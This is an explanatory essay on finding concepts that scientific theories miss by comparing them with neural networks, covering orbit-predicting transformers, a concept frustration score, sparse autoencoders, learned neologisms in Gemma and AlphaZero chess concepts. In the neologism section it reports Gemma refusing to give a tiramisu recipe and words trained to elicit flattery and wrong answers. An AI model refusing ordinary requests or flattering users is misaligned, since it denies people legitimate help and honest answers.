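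Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions in a solar system at 450 moments, with the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so they also had to guess what they were predicting, and all three models are now old.

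The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit network a "foundation model", a term for large models with many uses. The objection is reasonable because the network had 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a model with broader training would learn.

Liu's deeper objection, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, is that several theories may work equally well for a network that has only one task. A network can predict orbits by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did, just as people can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems, where ellipses would fail and Newton's laws would still work.

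Experiments by Liu and colleagues support this objection. Their networks that encoded ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than those that encoded forces, because fitting a curve to many past positions reduces the effect of noise. They also found that Vafa and colleagues had got worse results with exact coordinates than with separate symbols because small errors built up from one prediction to the next. Adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this.

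However, Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data, so they did not show that the original transformer had learned ellipses. Running the inductive bias probe on that transformer, with the shape of the ellipse as the state, would test this directly. Besides limiting a network's memory, another way to steer it towards Newton's theory is to build in part of the theory. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier project by Lemos and colleagues that built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravity from it.

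### What made it possible to assign the fault

In each case, researchers had a source of information that could disagree with the theory, the network or both.

| Case | Source of the outcome | What the comparison faulted | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee pain | Patients' reports | The grade, as a measure of what hurts | What the network sees in the knee |
| Proteins | A second database | Labels in Swiss-Prot | How often the network's features are wrong |
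| Detention | Judges' decisions | Earlier lists of what sways judges | Whether grooming itself has an effect |
| Orbits | The simulated law of gravity | The network's predictions of force | What the network computes instead |

The knee and detention studies compared predictions with outcomes. They did not need to find the theory's variables inside the network, so a badly chosen probe or alignment map could not have distorted their results. The comparison showed that the theory was missing something but did not identify what. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a separate procedure to put their two features into words, and the knee team had no such procedure.

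Researchers could say exactly what the network had failed to learn about the orbits because they had written the law themselves. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that a model deserves more trust where the truth is unknown if it succeeds where the truth is known. But if astronomers had only the positions of real planets and a network that predicted them almost perfectly, they could not tell from a mismatch with Newton's variables whether to doubt Newton's theory or the network. They would need another outcome that the two predicted differently, such as the path of a spacecraft passing close to a planet.

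## How can a missing concept be found and put into words?

The knee study showed that the radiologists' grade misses a source of pain, but it did not identify that source. To repair a theory, someone has to identify the missing concept and describe it well enough for other people to use. A bottleneck model's accuracy is little help in finding the concept, because the model can leak the missing information through the concepts it already has. Researchers have therefore looked for clues inside networks.

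### Contradictions between known concepts

Parisini and colleagues use their flat-Earth traveller to introduce *concept frustration*. The traveller expects the distances to the two poles to be negatively related. But both distances fall as depth increases, so they should tend to fall together, which suggests a positive relation. Concept frustration occurs when two known concepts relate with one sign, but their links to an unlabelled feature imply the opposite sign.

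The clash is a clue, but it is logically possible, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another if the correlations are weak enough (no stronger than −0.5 if all three correlations are equal).

To find such clashes, Parisini and colleagues represent each known concept as a vector, taken from a trained concept bottleneck, and each unlabelled feature as a pattern from a sparse autoencoder. If s measures similarity, known concepts r and l are frustrated by pattern j when

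sign s(r, l) ≠ sign[ s(r, j) · s(l, j) ]

The size of the clash is |s(r, j) · s(l, j)|. The overall score is the average of the largest clash for each pair of known concepts, counting a pair with no clash as zero.

The choice of s matters because many activations have nothing to do with the task. Parisini and colleagues train an ordinary network to give a yes-or-no answer from the activations. For each input, p is its probability of "yes", and the vector g describes how its answer would respond to a small change in each activation. They then compute

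F = average of p(1 − p)·ggᵀ

s(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv)

The average covers inputs with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where small changes matter most. Without F, the second formula is the ordinary cosine similarity.

Suppose there are three activations, and only the first two affect the answer, equally and independently. The two known concepts are (2, −1, 3) and (−1, 2, 3), and the unlabelled pattern is (−1, −1, 0). When similarity is weighted by the task, it is −0.8 between the known concepts and −0.32 between each of them and the pattern. The pattern frustrates the pair because the product of its two similarities is positive while the known concepts' similarity to each other is negative. This clash disappears under plain cosine similarity, which is +0.36 for the known concepts because they share a large value on the irrelevant third activation.

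The weighting cannot detect a missing concept if the ordinary network is linear. In that case, g points in the same direction for every input, so every similarity is +1 or −1. Then s(r, j) · s(l, j) always equals s(r, l), and the score is zero whatever the vocabulary lacks.

### Tests of the frustration score

Parisini and colleagues first simulated the traveller's problem 50 times on a round Earth and 50 times on a flat one, where depth has no connection with either distance. The task-weighted score averaged 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one. Plain similarity did not distinguish the two, with scores of 0.045 and 0.049. The task-weighted score was well above zero even on the flat Earth, so a single score means little without a comparison.

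They then simulated 600 datasets with 50 concepts each and gave the bottleneck labels for 10 to 40 of them. The missing concepts were independent of the known ones, or they reinforced or contradicted the relations between them. They also ran two tests on real data. In the first, the task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, with or without the intensity of the sentiment. In the second, the task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs using white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with or without a solid wing pattern.

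| Test | Task-weighted score | Bottleneck accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, missing concepts independent | 0.016 | 78.3% |
| Simulation, missing concepts reinforce | 0.028 | 71.8% |
| Simulation, missing concepts contradict | 0.037 | 69.9% |
| Sarcasm, intensity left out | 0.045 | 72.8% |
| Sarcasm, intensity included | 0.005 | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns, wing pattern left out | 0.068 | 63.9% |
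| Gulls and terns, wing pattern included | 0.006 | 75.5% |

In the simulations, contradictory missing concepts produced the highest scores, but reinforcing ones also raised the score. The score therefore partly reflects any missing concept related to the known ones.

A theorem explains how a missing concept can reduce accuracy. If all effects are linear and all variables follow normal distributions, the best accuracy anyone can get from the known concepts is

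1/2 + (1/π)·arctan √(S/N)

where S is the variance in the outcome that the known concepts can predict and N is the variance they cannot. Suppose the outcome depends equally on one known and one missing concept, and N = 1. If the two are unrelated, S = 1 and the best accuracy is 75%. If the missing concept tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit of the known one, S = 1.5² and the limit is 81%. If it tends to fall by 0.5, it cancels half of the known concept's effect, S = 0.5², and the limit is 65%.

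Real data may not satisfy these assumptions, and the theorem does not fully explain the simulations. When missing concepts were related to the known ones, the bottlenecks' average squared error in predicting the known concepts was 20 to 30 times as large, so poor training may explain part of the lost accuracy.

In both real tests, adding the third concept lowered the score, with p = 0.0488 in each. The p-values match because each test compared only ten pairs of scores, so few p-values were possible. The ten pairs also came from overlapping splits of the same data. Accuracy rose in both tests, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.058 for sarcasm and 0.097 for birds).

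The more serious limitation is that Parisini and colleagues knew the third concept and hid it. They measured whether the score fell when they put the concept back, but did not test whether the most frustrating pattern stood for intensity or wing pattern. The score is a promising way to detect an incomplete vocabulary, but these tests don't show that it can lead someone to a concept nobody has thought of.

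### Searching a list of patterns

A sparse autoencoder can supply thousands of candidate concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that discovering unknown concepts is its best use. They consider it a powerful tool for this, even if simpler methods are often better for acting on known concepts.

Kantamneni and others trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used an autoencoder's patterns did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly. This is unsurprising, since the patterns only approximate the activations and so lose some information. In another study, asking a language model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching pattern. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoders a lower priority.

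The best example of discovery is a study of news headlines by Movva and others. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, selected the patterns that predicted engagement, and had a language model name each pattern. Each name became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder, and human raters found them more helpful.

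An unreliable pattern can still be useful because it only has to suggest the concept. A pattern that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector of protests, but it may still lead researchers to a correct hypothesis. Once they have named the concept, they can label headlines for it directly and ignore the pattern.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. The concept may still be familiar, as the Nudix box was to biologists whose database lacked a label for it. Searching through patterns should therefore work best when a theory has overlooked a familiar variable. If nobody has the concept, a language model has to name the pattern with existing words and may choose one that is only roughly right. Peng and colleagues also accept that the line between known and unknown isn't strict, because newer autoencoder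 methods have had some success with known concepts.

In the method from *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, a user lists any concepts they choose, a second model marks where each one appears in a set of images, and the user can revise the list after seeing the explanations. This can correct a vocabulary that is too small or too coarse, but the user still has to think of the words.

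### Patterns that depend on the training

Different autoencoders can give different lists of candidates for the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two runs disagree, there is no good reason to treat either list as the one set of units in which the network works, though a pattern from either run may still be real.

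The training objective can also change which cases a concept covers. Suppose a network represents every animal with one direction and adds a second, perpendicular direction for dogs, both of length 1. A dictionary with these two directions needs both to represent a dog, so its penalty, λ‖z‖₁, is 2λ. Another dictionary keeps the "animal" direction but represents dogs with a single direction of length 1, halfway between the two. That direction needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors the second dictionary, which doesn't use its "animal" direction for dogs.

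Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" pattern is inactive for dogs. Researchers call this *absorption*. Someone who inspected the pattern would find a strange concept, "animal other than a dog", that came from the penalty rather than the network. *Sparse but Wrong*, another paper on autoencoders, attributes incorrect features to setting the wrong number of patterns to be active at once.

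It makes sense to train several autoencoders with different settings and prioritize candidates that recur. Recurrence doesn't prove that a candidate is a real concept, because every run may share the same bias toward combined patterns. The frustration score also needs checking across several autoencoders, because it depends on the single most contradictory pattern in one autoencoder's dictionary.

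### The case for new words

If no existing word fits a pattern, researchers could coin one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and networks divide up the world differently, and argue that familiar labels encourage researchers to overlook this. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word for the network's version of sentiment would remind people that it might differ from theirs.

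New words should also have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little.

Hewitt and colleagues add such *neologisms* to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers put a new word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair the requests with answers that show the concept. They then train the new word's embedding on these pairs and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

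In one experiment, the language model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It usually guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. With a new word trained to mean "diverse", its guesses varied much more.

That word taught the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave ones it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for "extremely not" good answers, it refused in one case to give a recipe for tiramisu, and the average rating was 3.2.

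### Asking a model what its new words mean

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts and then asked Gemma what the words meant. A stronger model summarised Gemma's replies in a description. In a *plug-in evaluation*, the researchers replaced the new word with this description, or with a single synonym that Gemma had suggested, and checked whether the answers still showed the concept. The table shows what share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each version closed.

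| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma could clearly use the word for "frequent use of 'like'", but the description captured little of its meaning. A description can also fail in the opposite way, by controlling a model without explaining anything to a person. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers, which the researchers took to be a mistake. But asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and shortened another model's replies too. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

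People could already name most of the seven concepts, so the experiments are more informative about teaching models than about learning from them. A later experiment came closer to a machine concept by using a word for answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% with examples in the prompt. But the word can work without anyone knowing what makes those answers more probable. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both papers, acknowledges that it is still unclear when models can describe learned concepts.

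The original position paper also answers the objection that people already have enough words because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but in making it they concede that the old vocabulary could express the idea. For Othello, the ordinary words "mine" and "yours" were enough once someone thought of trying them.

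Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues instead expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as models surpass human abilities. Other critics would prefer a complete map of a network's circuits. But biologists have mapped all the neural connections of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and the map was not enough to understand it.

A new word could also learn an arbitrary mixture of habits as easily as a coherent concept, because its embedding is a long list of adjustable numbers. Training words on randomly chosen groups of answers would show how well the method fits answers that were not chosen to share a concept.

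### Chess concepts without names

People can learn a concept that has no name from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with concepts from a chess program that had learned by playing against itself and become stronger than any human.

AlphaZero compares possible sequences of moves before choosing one. To find a concept, the researchers looked for the sparsest vector v that separated a sequence it preferred from those it rejected:

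minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred sequence, and zₜ⁻ is the list for a rejected sequence. Positions that meet the same condition are used as examples of the concept.

To find which of these vectors could be used for teaching, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Passing this second filter is a reasonable sign that a concept is new, but some players may still know a concept that is absent from a sample of human games.

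Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
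|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but calculating it across concepts from the published counts gives at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than their figure suggests.

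In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the move "clever" and improved from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

The researchers could describe such ideas only roughly. They noted that any description in ordinary language would make a new concept resemble old ones, and that a truly new one might need its own term. They also fitted a graph of relations between concepts, which linked this concept to the familiar ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces.

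The study is encouraging but has no human control group. When the researchers taught the weaker AlphaZero, they compared the concept's examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They didn't do this for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for surprising moves. The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) reported that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

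### Testing a proposed concept

No source sets out a full test for a missing concept, but these studies suggest that one should use new data. Suppose a researcher searches 10,000 independent patterns for one that predicts a theory's errors in 500 cases. Even if all the patterns are useless, the best will correlate with the errors at about 0.18 by chance. The researcher should settle the concept's definition first, then label new cases without looking at the network or the outcomes, and check whether adding the concept improves the theory's predictions.

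The concept should also be compared with rivals found through an equally extensive search. One way to create a rival is to shuffle the outcomes among the original cases and repeat the whole search, including the choice of pattern and the naming. Another is to search the same number of patterns from a network with random weights. Each rival should add as many adjustable numbers to the theory as the proposed concept does. If the rivals improve predictions on new cases just as much, the improvement is no reason to accept the concept.

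The outcome test can show how much of the gap the concept fills. If the concept is what the theory lacked, adding it should bring the theory's predictions closer to the outcomes and leave little for the network to correct, so c should fall towards zero. The new cases should include some from places where a shortcut would fail.

Finally, people who have never seen the network should be able to apply the concept. One group could receive the definition or a set of examples, while a second group studies the same number of random cases with the network's answers. The first group should label new cases more consistently, or solve more of them. The word "lack", used to mean brevity, would fail this test, although it passed the test on Gemma. If people fail, the network may still have the concept, since the teaching may have been poor, but the concept is not part of a human theory until people can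 apply it.
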